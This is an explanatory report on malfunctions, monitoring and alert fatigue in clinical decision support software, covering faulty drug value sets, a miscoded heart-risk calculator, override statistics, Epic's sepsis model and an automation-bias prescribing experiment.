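| Sound design, built incorrectly | 14 | An alert for an inhaled steroid also fired for the nasal spray |
| Faulty design | 11 | A rule meant for all heparins (blood thinners) left out one type |
| New code or term missing from the rule | 10 | A rule for monitoring carbamazepine, a seizure drug, ignored a new brand |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An import routine scrambled diagnosis codes |
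| Transfer between computer systems | 7 | An unfinished rule went live along with finished ones |
| New kind of value | 6 | The system began to store weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an external service | 4 | A drug classification service stopped working |
| Text that did not match the rule | 3 | An alert described narrower criteria than it used |
| Accidental switching on or off | 2 | A flu vaccine reminder stayed off all season |
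| Change to a shared component | 1 | An edit intended for one rule also altered another |

Of the 68 rules, 37 had been faulty since they went live, and the other 31 had worked at first. In 33 cases the alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Most of the others showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. Users reported 37 of the faults, and reviews of firing logs found 17. Because users mostly report alerts they can see, missing alerts probably make up more than 18 in every 68 faults.

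The taxonomy's ten causes of malfunction do not include outdated medical guidance. This is partly because a rule that gives outdated advice still works as designed, so it does not meet the definition of a malfunction. The omission is therefore not evidence that outdated advice is rare.

### Eye drops that count as heart drugs

A new drug product can cause a rule to malfunction even if nobody has changed the rule. Rules usually identify a type of drug, such as beta blockers, using a value set, which is a list of the codes for that type. Many value sets include every form of an ingredient, whether the patient swallows it or puts it in the eye. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose because the software handled such differences badly.

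Several organisations had an alert that recommended a beta blocker for certain heart patients. It did not fire for patients who used timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because timolol was on the alert's list of beta blockers, so these patients could miss a drug they needed. Another alert looked for smokers who were not receiving treatment to help them stop. In 2021, US regulators approved a nasal spray for dry eyes that contains varenicline, previously known as a stop-smoking tablet. The spray was automatically added to the list of stop-smoking drugs, and the alert no longer appeared for smokers who used it. One of the researchers checked the list after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

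Comments from users who had received an unnecessary alert revealed three of the nine faults. One user wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" after the software recommended blood tests that are needed only when a patient takes the drug by mouth or injection. A patient on the varenicline spray triggered no alert, so users had nothing to comment on.

One organisation had set its duplicate-drug alert to ignore pairs of drugs given by different routes. This makes sense for a shampoo and a tablet, but it also suppressed the warning when a patient on an oral blood thinner received an injected one, a combination that is probably inappropriate and can be dangerous. Someone with pharmaceutical knowledge therefore has to decide for each drug whether the route matters.

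### When the medical content changes

In 2014, NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, lowered its threshold for recommending statins from a 20% to a 10% risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. A reminder still set to 20% would have kept firing for the same patients as before, so its log would have looked normal, but it would have missed everyone with a risk between 10% and 20%.

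A change in hospital policy can affect an alert even when the alert itself has not changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines a Mayo Clinic alert that warned when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023, overrides of this alert rose sharply, and it came to account for almost 10% of all overridden alerts. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Around that time, however, Mayo had ended its universal COVID-19 mask requirement and begun requiring masks only around high-risk patients.

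The new masking policy only partly explained the overrides. Most of them came from one site, where many nurses were new and the infection rules were more complex than elsewhere. The hospital had designed the alert for infection control administrators, and the bedside nurses who now received it considered the task outside their role. Al Wahsh and colleagues do not separate these effects, so the case is weaker evidence than a rule that recommends a superseded treatment would be. It does show that an alert can become unsuitable while its code stays the same. The rise in dismissals was a clue in the log, but if users had kept following the alert, the log would have looked normal.

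Frequent vendor updates keep a drug knowledge base current but do not make it complete. In May 2019, a large hospital in Seoul switched from a knowledge base that the vendor updated monthly to a cheaper one updated weekly. The new one covered fewer drugs and had no warnings about duplicate drugs or drugs unsuitable for a patient's disease. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency department orders before and after the switch.

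The overall share of orders with an alert rose only slightly, from 12.6% to 14.1%, but the share for individual drugs changed much more. Alerts on the painkiller ketorolac fell from 62.2% of orders to 8.3%, while those on one form of sodium bicarbonate rose from 0.1% to 57.5%. Although physicians and patients were much the same as before, a physician who had learned which orders triggered alerts could no longer rely on that experience. Jung and colleagues did not judge which alerts were correct, so the old software may have warned about ketorolac too often, or the new software may have missed real dangers.

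### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

Many general practitioners (GPs) in England use QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. SystmOne, a record system made by the company TPP, includes the calculator. In April 2016, TPP discovered that the calculator in SystmOne could give wrong scores.

Geddes explains in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that the fault lay in how SystmOne filled in the calculator. The software took each patient's medical history from coded entries in the record, but some of the links between codes and calculator fields were wrong. Scores dating back to 2009 might be inaccurate. The formula was sound, and the online version worked correctly, as did the built-in version if the GP cleared the fields and typed in the information by hand.

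Doing that would have been an independent check, but the calculator filled in the fields so that GPs would not have to. A wrong score was also hard to recognise. A mammogram recommendation for a baby boy is obviously an error, but a GP who sees a risk of 9% has no simple way of knowing that it should be 11%. That difference could decide whether the patient was offered a statin.

The regulator had the tool switched off, and TPP corrected it in June 2016. The regulator's statement (MHRA, 2016) said that the calculator might have overestimated or underestimated patients' risk, but that the overall risk to them was low. NHS England later confirmed that the fault had affected 260,000 patients, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. Both statements can be true because most errors were small and changed treatment only if they moved a patient across a threshold. But nobody could easily tell how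 many patients had received the wrong treatment. The new scores used current data, so they also reflected patients' ageing and any new conditions. If a patient on a statin now had a low score, the GP could not know whether the original score had been wrong or the statin had worked.

The fault also created work for GPs, who had to review records that the software had already assessed. An average SystmOne practice had up to about 100 patients to review. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, which TPP funded. For 260,000 patients, that would be about £1.7 million.

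### Why clinicians don't notice a missing alert

As with the blood potassium result misfiled as urine, nothing prompts a clinician to look for a missing alert. A clinician who remembers that a patient on amiodarone needs a thyroid test will order it anyway, and one who has forgotten will see an ordinary screen, so neither has much reason to call the help desk.

One case that Wright and colleagues collected in 2018 involved hospital software that checked whether a scan was appropriate for the patient. A connection failed, and the software, which normally produced more than 1,000 alerts a day, gave physicians no advice for four days. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out only because an automatic monitor detected that the count had fallen to zero. Some physicians may have found the alerts a nuisance and been glad not to receive them.

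The harm from a missing alert depends on how well people still check. In the earlier worked example, 4% of bad orders got past the pharmacist and the nurse before the hospital had any software. If the software fails and they still check as well as they did then, 4% get through again. But if they have come to rely on the software and each catches only 40%, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, get through. That is nine times the original rate, and it lasts until someone discovers the fault.

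Prictor describes a South Korean hospital whose decision support for high-risk drugs was supposed to stop orders above the maximum dose. Such orders became rarer, but nine still got through. Staff re-examined the program and found an error, and after correcting it they found no more such orders. A physician who trusted the software to block excessive doses would have been reassured when it let an order through.

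Logs cannot show how many clinicians miss a step because the software did not prompt them. They record what the software displayed, not whether a physician would have ordered a thyroid test without the software. Experiments measure these omission errors better. The researchers who built the 2018 taxonomy considered classifying the malfunctions by their effect on patients but did not have enough information.

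### Monitoring how often alerts fire

A hospital that watched its logs continuously could have noticed the missing lead reminders within days instead of years. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, used five years of data from 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University to test two ways of detecting such failures. One had an expert inspect a graph of each alert, and the other used a statistical method called a control chart to find unusual counts.

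A control chart compares each new count with the average. For such counts, the usual limits are the average plus or minus three times its square root. If an alert fires 100 times in a typical month, any month below 70 or above 130 is suspicious. These limits would catch a sudden stop but could miss a slow decline, so the researchers also tested for other patterns, such as eight or more counts in a row on the same side of the average. A test like this might have caught the gradual decline in the thyroid reminder.

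The expert found 21 suspicious patterns. Four turned out to be malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine. No user or analyst had noticed any of the four before. In one, pharmacy staff updated a drug list and unknowingly bypassed the special entry that triggered an alert about enoxaparin, a blood thinner. In another, a reminder to record cancer patients' height, which physicians need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when the hospital closed the clinic's department in the software. The four cases suggest that a hospital with more than 200 alerts can expect to find one or two malfunctions a year.

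Kassakian and colleagues report that the control charts had a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, which means that the expert had also judged 29% of the flagged alerts suspicious. These figures count all 21 of the expert's suspicious patterns as correct, including the eight with innocent explanations. The charts flagged 62 alerts, of which at most four, or about 6%, were confirmed malfunctions. The real share may be higher because some of the nine unexplained patterns were probably faults too. Even so, the people who maintain alerts would have to investigate many false alarms and could develop alert fatigue themselves.

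Those investigations were harder because the team was sometimes looking for a change made five years earlier, and the record system had overwritten old versions of the rules. A hospital is much more likely to explain a drop if it investigates that same week and keeps every version of its rules.

Monitoring can still miss faults. The charts did not work for 72 of the 226 alerts, which had no period stable enough for comparison. A rule that has been wrong since its first day has no normal period either, and more than half of the 68 malfunctions in the taxonomy were of this kind. At the Seoul hospital, anyone watching only the overall alert rate would have missed nearly all of the changes to individual drugs.

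### Testing rules and reviewing patients' charts

In a regression test, staff run existing rules on invented patients after a change to check that the rules still give the right answers. An invented two-year-old with no lead test would have exposed the lead fault immediately, and a two-month-old boy would have exposed the faulty upgrade. Wright and colleagues recommended running such tests in the live system after every change to decision support and every major software upgrade, and having someone other than the rule's builder run them.

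Kassakian and colleagues consider this too simple. Staff constantly change other parts of a record system, such as drug lists and clinic departments, and testing every alert after every change is probably not feasible. Automated tests would make this less work, but their usefulness depends on which invented patients they include. If the Boston hospital had tested with an old invented patient whose amiodarone was recorded under code 40, the thyroid reminder would have passed every test for three years. Only a test patient whose amiodarone was ordered after the code changed would have revealed the fault.

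Some faults are easier to find by searching the lists themselves. In 2022, Wright and colleagues advised hospitals to look for value sets that contain both a form of a drug that reaches the bloodstream and one that does not, since this combination is often a mistake. They also suggested automatically alerting analysts whenever a familiar drug becomes available by a new route. Such an alert would have given analysts another way to find the varenicline fault, which was discovered through a Facebook advertisement.

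Reviewing patients' charts can reveal both missing alerts and rules that never worked, because the reviewer starts with the patient rather than the alert log. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes an alert for people with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Its developers, who were watching it unusually closely for a trial, found eight malfunctions, mainly through chart review and comments from clinicians. A hospital with thousands of alerts could not give each one this much attention, but it could review a few charts for the alerts whose failure would be most dangerous.

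### Owners, expiry dates and the Mayo screening method

None of these methods reliably finds outdated medical advice, because a test compares the rule with its specification, which may also be out of date. Someone has to compare the content with current guidance. Al Wahsh and colleagues conclude that every alert needs an owner in clinical practice who remains responsible for it after launch. Such owners would be a sensible addition to the committees and analysts who maintain rules, but one owner per alert may not be enough. In Oregon, a reminder to give the flu vaccine before discharge stayed off for two whole seasons because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times.

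An expiry date would make the owner review an alert even when its log looked normal. None of these studies tested expiry dates. If the software switched an alert off on its expiry date, a forgotten review would produce another missing alert, so it would be safer to notify the owner and a deputy and leave the alert running. Mayo's hospitals had about 3,125 different alerts in the first half of 2023, and reviewing each one every year would mean about 12 reviews every working day. Hospitals could review advice on dangerous drugs every year and minor reminders less often.

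Mayo's own method is quicker, but it is designed to find a different problem. Al Wahsh and colleagues ranked about 1,500 interruptive alerts by how often users overrode them and looked for sudden changes. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had a steady pattern, while three had risen sharply. More than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff then discussed the results, and focus groups investigated the isolation alert because the panel did not know it well.

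With this method, the hospital used its existing tools and regular meetings to identify the main sources of interruption. The method also revealed conflicts between roles. One alert prompted physicians to verify the drugs a patient took at home, but it fired if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished. Users overrode it 99% of the time. The team recommended a silent version of the isolation alert that only infection control administrators would receive. The paper gives no alert counts from after the redesign, so it is unclear how much the redesign helped.

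Mayo's method starts with alerts that users override, so it could miss faults that stop an alert from appearing, like the one that began in Boston in 2009. It also excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Al Wahsh and colleagues use "malfunction" for any undesired output, so many of the alerts they identified were working as designed but reached the wrong person or appeared at the wrong time. The method is useful for reducing unnecessary alerts, but a hospital needs to monitor how often alerts fire and review charts to find missing ones.

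*Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) lists 47 precautions that experts considered worth taking. Many organisations lack the staff and money to adopt them all, according to a summary by Circle Informatics, *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018). The experts also asked how hospitals and software vendors should share responsibility.

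Under Australian law, much of the responsibility stays with the clinician. Prictor imagines a patient who is already taking a drug that acts as both an alpha blocker and a beta blocker. The software does not recognise the drug as a beta blocker and recommends another, the clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose. Prictor thinks a court would probably find the clinician negligent for relying on the software without checking the patient's drugs. Clinicians must therefore "be on guard against the very system" that is supposed to help them. The clinician in this case had a recommendation to check against the drug list, but if the fault had been a missing alert, the clinician would have had to think of the problem unprompted.

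## Override records: how alert volume and design affect attention

Software records whether users cancel an order, change it or go ahead after each alert, so researchers can count these responses. Overrides usually far outnumber changes. When a harm is rare, even a clinician who considers every warning carefully will override most of them, so a high override rate does not prove that clinicians ignore safety warnings.

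### Why most alerts for rare harms are false

In an invented example, physicians place 10,000 orders, of which 50 are dangerous. An alert with 90% sensitivity fires for 45 of the 50. Its specificity is 95%, so it also fires for 5% of the 9,950 safe orders, or about 498. The physicians see about 543 alerts, of which 45 (8%) flag a dangerous order.

If *p* is the share of orders that are dangerous, the share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

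sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because only 9% of alerts would then be right. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would make 31% of alerts right. Nearly half would be right if the original alert were used only in a group of patients for whom 5% of orders are dangerous.

A physician who judged this alert correctly every time would override it 92% of the time, while one who dismissed it unread would override it 100% of the time. The rates differ by only eight percentage points, but the first physician would stop 45 dangerous orders and the second would stop none. An employee who maintained alerts in Boston considered a 20% acceptance rate very good. Physicians could reach that rate with this alert only by changing at least 64 safe orders.

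### Override rates in clinics and hospitals

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about tests, vaccines and other recommended care, plus almost 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

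Two other studies come from a hospital in Seoul where medication warnings appear beside the order and users can continue without responding. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, counted 2.7 million of these warnings over 18 months. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed a sample from the emergency department.

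In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease at 15 US clinics. The most recent figures come from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs.

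| Setting and period | Alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| New York clinics, 2010–2013 | Drug interactions and allergies | Over 99% |
| New York clinics, 2010–2013 | Reminders about recommended care | About 80% |
| Seoul hospital, 2016–2017 | Medication warnings that do not interrupt | 61.9% |
| Seoul emergency department, 2019–2020 | Sample from 20 often-overridden warnings | 92.9% |
| US primary care, 2021–2022 | Blood pressure in kidney disease | 59.6%, with another 14.6% deferred |
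| Several specialties, 2020–2024 | Painkillers and genes | 37% |

The override rate for the painkiller warnings was 40% in 2024 and had stayed between 34% and 40% since 2020. Override rates for medication alerts in general can still exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026.

Prescribers overrode 60% of the painkiller warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that the patient had not been harmed before. They also overrode a smaller share of warnings for patients who break the drugs down most slowly (30%) than for those who do so at an intermediate rate (39%), which suggests that at least some prescribers read the warning. Emergency staff overrode 4% of these warnings, compared with 52% in family and internal medicine, perhaps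 because family doctors more often renew a drug the patient already takes.

Researchers also count overrides differently, so the rates in the table are not strictly comparable. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), a systematic review of 39 studies, explains the two main methods. Some researchers count only the buttons that users click inside the alert. Others also search the chart for later changes, because a prescriber may dismiss a warning about warfarin and then lower the dose. In three studies that used both methods, searching the chart raised the acceptance rate from 18% to 47%, from 26% to 41%, and from 40% to 66%. However, some prescribers would have made those changes without an alert.

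In Seoul, by contrast, searching the chart increased the number of overrides found. The software's log recorded 200 overrides among 382 sampled alerts, but Park and colleagues found that many physicians who had seemed to accept an alert placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting these repeat orders as overrides brought the total to 355.

### Which overrides were appropriate

A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse in Seoul reviewed the patients' charts and judged that 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. They also judged that physicians had responded appropriately to 353 alerts (92.4%).

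The second figure is high mainly because most alerts were inappropriate and physicians rightly overrode them. Physicians also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, more than half, but these mistakes made up only 4% of all overrides.

Park and colleagues left out drug interactions and chose alerts that physicians often overrode, so 7.3% is not the rate for the whole department. The reviewers had only fair agreement on whether a response was appropriate (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only 28 alerts were appropriate, so a few different judgments would change the result considerably. The study did not measure whether the 15 overrides harmed anyone.

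The reasons that users give for overrides might be an easier way to identify inappropriate alerts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined overrides in the intensive care units of a large US hospital, where users could choose "Inaccurate warning" from a list of reasons. They chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked the 93 that concerned allergies, doses or interactions and judged 61 of those overrides (66%) appropriate.

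Allergy overrides were right most often, in 40 of 48 cases. One alert fired because the patient's heparin allergy record included the saline in the product, and the new drug also came in saline. Staff corrected that record but changed no other allergy records.

The reviewers judged none of the 15 overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate. Most involved drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the reviewers counted an override as wrong if the interaction put the patient at any risk. They would have counted it as wrong even if a physician had accepted the risk because intensive care staff were watching the patient closely. But the warnings were accurate, and a hospital that retired them because users had called them inaccurate would have removed valid warnings.

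Other override reasons describe plans that clinicians may not carry out. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which prescribers often said they would monitor the patient instead of changing the order. Researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases.

### Cognitive overload and learned disregard

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. The other is learned disregard, in which clinicians respond well to a new alert but pay less attention as they get used to it. Ancker and colleagues, who call the second desensitization, point out that the two explanations imply different remedies. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, and could counter learned disregard by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

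The data fit the overload explanation better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Repeated alerts, which the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. The results for drug alerts were in the same direction but less certain, because clinicians accepted so few of them.

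The median clinician received about three reminders per visit. If the link is causal, adding a fourth would lower the acceptance rate to 70% of its previous level, so clinicians would accept about 7% fewer reminders in total (4 × 0.7 = 2.8, compared with 3). This is only an estimate, because the study compared clinicians with one another and did not add reminders experimentally.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. Annual totals are a crude measure of workload, though, because a part-time physician with very short appointments may be more rushed than a full-time colleague who sees more people. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is not what we would expect if they were overloaded. Ancker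 and colleagues suggest that this may be because some patients take many drugs.

To test whether clinicians learn to disregard reminders, the team followed six new ones for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and in an earlier trial physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

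It is also hard to tell why clinicians override repeated alerts. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a source of overload because they rarely contain new information, but clinicians could also learn to ignore an alert by seeing it repeatedly. When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first. The 99.9% rate may reflect habit, or the clinicians may have made a considered decision and had no reason to change it.

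In a later study from Seoul, Cha and colleagues found that overrides began to increase after 12 months, and the override rate was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first year. A study with six months of follow-up could miss a change this slow. But the number of alerts in Seoul rose at about the same time, and overrides increased most among doctors who received the most alerts, so the cause could be overload rather than a gradual decline in attention.

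The two processes probably reinforce each other. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is right. In the invented example, a physician who accepted 8% of the alerts at random would stop only about four of the 45 dangerous orders the alert had flagged. This physician's override rate would be 92%, the same as that of the physician who judged every alert correctly.

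### Wording, timing and default choices

There is little evidence about how to word an alert. Participants in a European workshop, described in *On the alert*, found many alerts hard to see and understand, and thought they could make users feel criticised. Hussain and colleagues suggest that large red capitals may seem patronising, but found few attempts to write politer alerts.

The evidence about timing and defaults is better, and comes mostly from the study by Samal and colleagues. Their alert appeared when a physician opened the patient's chart, because that was the only step all the physicians shared at which they could still prescribe the drug. Samal and colleagues call it a hard stop, but physicians could dismiss it by giving a reason or asking for a reminder at the next visit. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA is the record system's abbreviation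 for this kind of alert). Another had not yet met the patient when the alert appeared. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a chart.

Physicians most often overrode the blood pressure alert because they planned to repeat the measurement. This is sensible, since blood pressure can be temporarily high in a clinic. The alert prompted them to make a treatment decision before they had the information to make it.

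The alert contained orders for a drug and a blood test that were already ticked. Clicking "accept" moved the orders to a list, where they still needed a signature. Physicians signed only about a third of them. For the two main types of blood pressure drug, they signed 33% and 39% of the orders to start treatment, but 12% and 14% of the orders to adjust the dose. They placed the blood test from 28% of the alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test.

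Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a patient caught a drug order that a physician seemed to have signed by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The physician replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and removed it.

Counting only clicks inside the alert understates its influence. Physicians who could see the alert signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for physicians who could not. Many of those who saw the alert must have read its advice, dismissed it and ordered the treatment later in the visit.

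Hussain and colleagues also looked at severity tiers, shortcuts for common corrections and requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert. None of these features clearly increased acceptance, but there were too few studies to rule out a benefit. The severity of an alert also depends on the care setting. In an example from the European workshop, a warning that two drugs together may cause excessive sedation matters in general practice but is pointless for a patient under anaesthetic.

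Local settings can have a large effect too. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (September 2026) compared hospitals whose staff used the pumps' dose limits about equally often. Alert and override rates still differed markedly, which suggests that the limits themselves were part of the cause.

### Sending the alert to someone else

Interruptive pop-ups for prescribers made up 83% of the designs that Hussain and colleagues reviewed, and prescribers accepted them least. In the 22 studies that measured acceptance by checking the chart for later changes, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from these pop-ups and 62% from other designs. Four of the seven other designs sent the alert to a pharmacist, two used fax or mail, and one checked the orders only when the prescriber asked. Hussain and colleagues conclude that tailoring alerts to clinical roles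 was the only alternative that appeared to increase acceptance.

One proposed reason that prescribers accept more advice from pharmacists than from alerts is that pharmacists give it more politely and prescribers are used to consulting them. Pharmacists also discard irrelevant alerts before calling anyone. In the invented example, where 45 of the 543 alerts were correct, a pharmacist who passed on only those 45 might have almost all of that advice accepted. The alerts would be no more accurate, and sorting them at one minute each would take the pharmacist about nine hours. The four pharmacist studies also mostly concerned antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, and prescribers may be especially willing to take advice on these.

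Role tailoring, such as sending alerts to pharmacists instead of prescribers, moves false alerts to another profession unless the hospital also reduces their number. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Prescribers who no longer see the alerts also depend more heavily on the pharmacist's check.

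In the New York data, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill their patients were. Both groups still overrode about 99% or more of the alerts. Nurse practitioners may have accepted more because they followed guidelines more closely or had less training in pharmacology. The study did not assess whether accepting the alerts was right.

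Some alerts reach people who can do little with them. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe an alert at Mayo Clinic that prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. It could fire because depression was on the patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient had come in for something else. The alert also offered no way to act. Another alert, intended for emergency department staff, fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

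Nurses face a similar burden from devices that monitor patients continuously. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of such alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff had disabled alarms because they found the number unsustainable.

### False alarms and missed cases in the Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, a learned model, produced many false alarms and missed most cases. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

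The model flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%). Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it correctly flagged. Of all the flagged patients, 183 (about one in 38) had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two accuracy figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its alerts depended partly on the clinicians' judgment.

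Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version combines many small decision trees, can learn from a hospital's own records, and uses a standard definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions in 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems.

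The second version was better everywhere. It ranked patients correctly 82–92% of the time, compared with 65–84% for the first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7–14%. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

At that threshold, the model still misses two in five cases, and it cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues excluded the 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria before they had a usable score. If these patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so they could not tell whether the model finds patients whom clinicians never treat. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used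 the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

The number of false alarms depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model, without local training, at three Boston-area hospitals. Counting each patient once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff may see several alerts for the same patient. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the model ranked patients correctly only 62% of the time.

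Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a period after the first, such as eight hours. This reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this approach, correct ranking fell to 53%, barely better than chance, because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct alert. Silencing repeat alerts makes sense for a drug interaction if nothing has changed since the clinician's first decision, but a patient's risk of sepsis can change within hours. The simulation may exaggerate the harm, since a nurse who has seen an early alert may watch the patient more closely even after the alerts stop.

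## Simulated prescribing: do people verify less when software checks first?

In a simulation, researchers can record every reference page a participant opens and plant errors that trigger no alert. Override records include neither the pages opened nor these errors. Researchers can also switch the alerts off for some patients to compare the same participants with and without decision support, which hospital data rarely allow.

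### 120 students and nine invented patients

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student used a mock ordering system to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of drugs, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The students had to leave out any drug they thought was an error and prescribe the rest. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

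For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it warned only about the unsafe drug. For the last three, it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to these three kinds of support.

The students could open a standard reference, the Australian Medicines Handbook, from the prescribing screen or from the alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they "should always double check", and that they should trust the handbook if it disagreed with an alert.

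| Errors | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe drug (omission error) | 159 (49%) | 28 (8%) | 277 (78%) |
| Left out the safe comparison drug (commission error) | 24 (7%) | 18 (5%) | 229 (64%) |
| Other errors, mostly in transcription | 137 | 86 | 91 |
| Total | 320 | 132 | 597 |

The percentages are shares of the scenarios in each column. Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. With incorrect alerts, students missed the unsafe drug in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% when they had no software. This 29-percentage-point difference is the main evidence that they relied on the software to find errors they would otherwise have found themselves. They also left out a safe drug in almost two thirds of the scenarios where the software wrongly warned about it.

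The students overrode 8% of the correct alerts, giving reasons such as "patient usual dose". Many who overrode a false alarm explained that the handbook listed no such problem.

One weakness of the design is that the two failures always occurred together. A student who had just dealt with a false alarm may have thought that the patient's one problem was solved and stopped looking. The experiment therefore cannot show how many errors people miss when the software gives no alert at all, as happened for many patients with the thyroid reminder in Boston.

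### Complexity and interruptions

Lyell and colleagues expected students to rely more on alerts in complex cases or after an interruption. Simple cases had three drugs, while complex ones had eight and more medical history to check them against. In some simple cases, a dose calculation interrupted the students, who had to finish it before continuing.

Neither interruptions nor complexity made a significant difference. With incorrect alerts, students missed the unsafe drug in 79% of simple cases, 79% of interrupted cases and 75% of complex cases.

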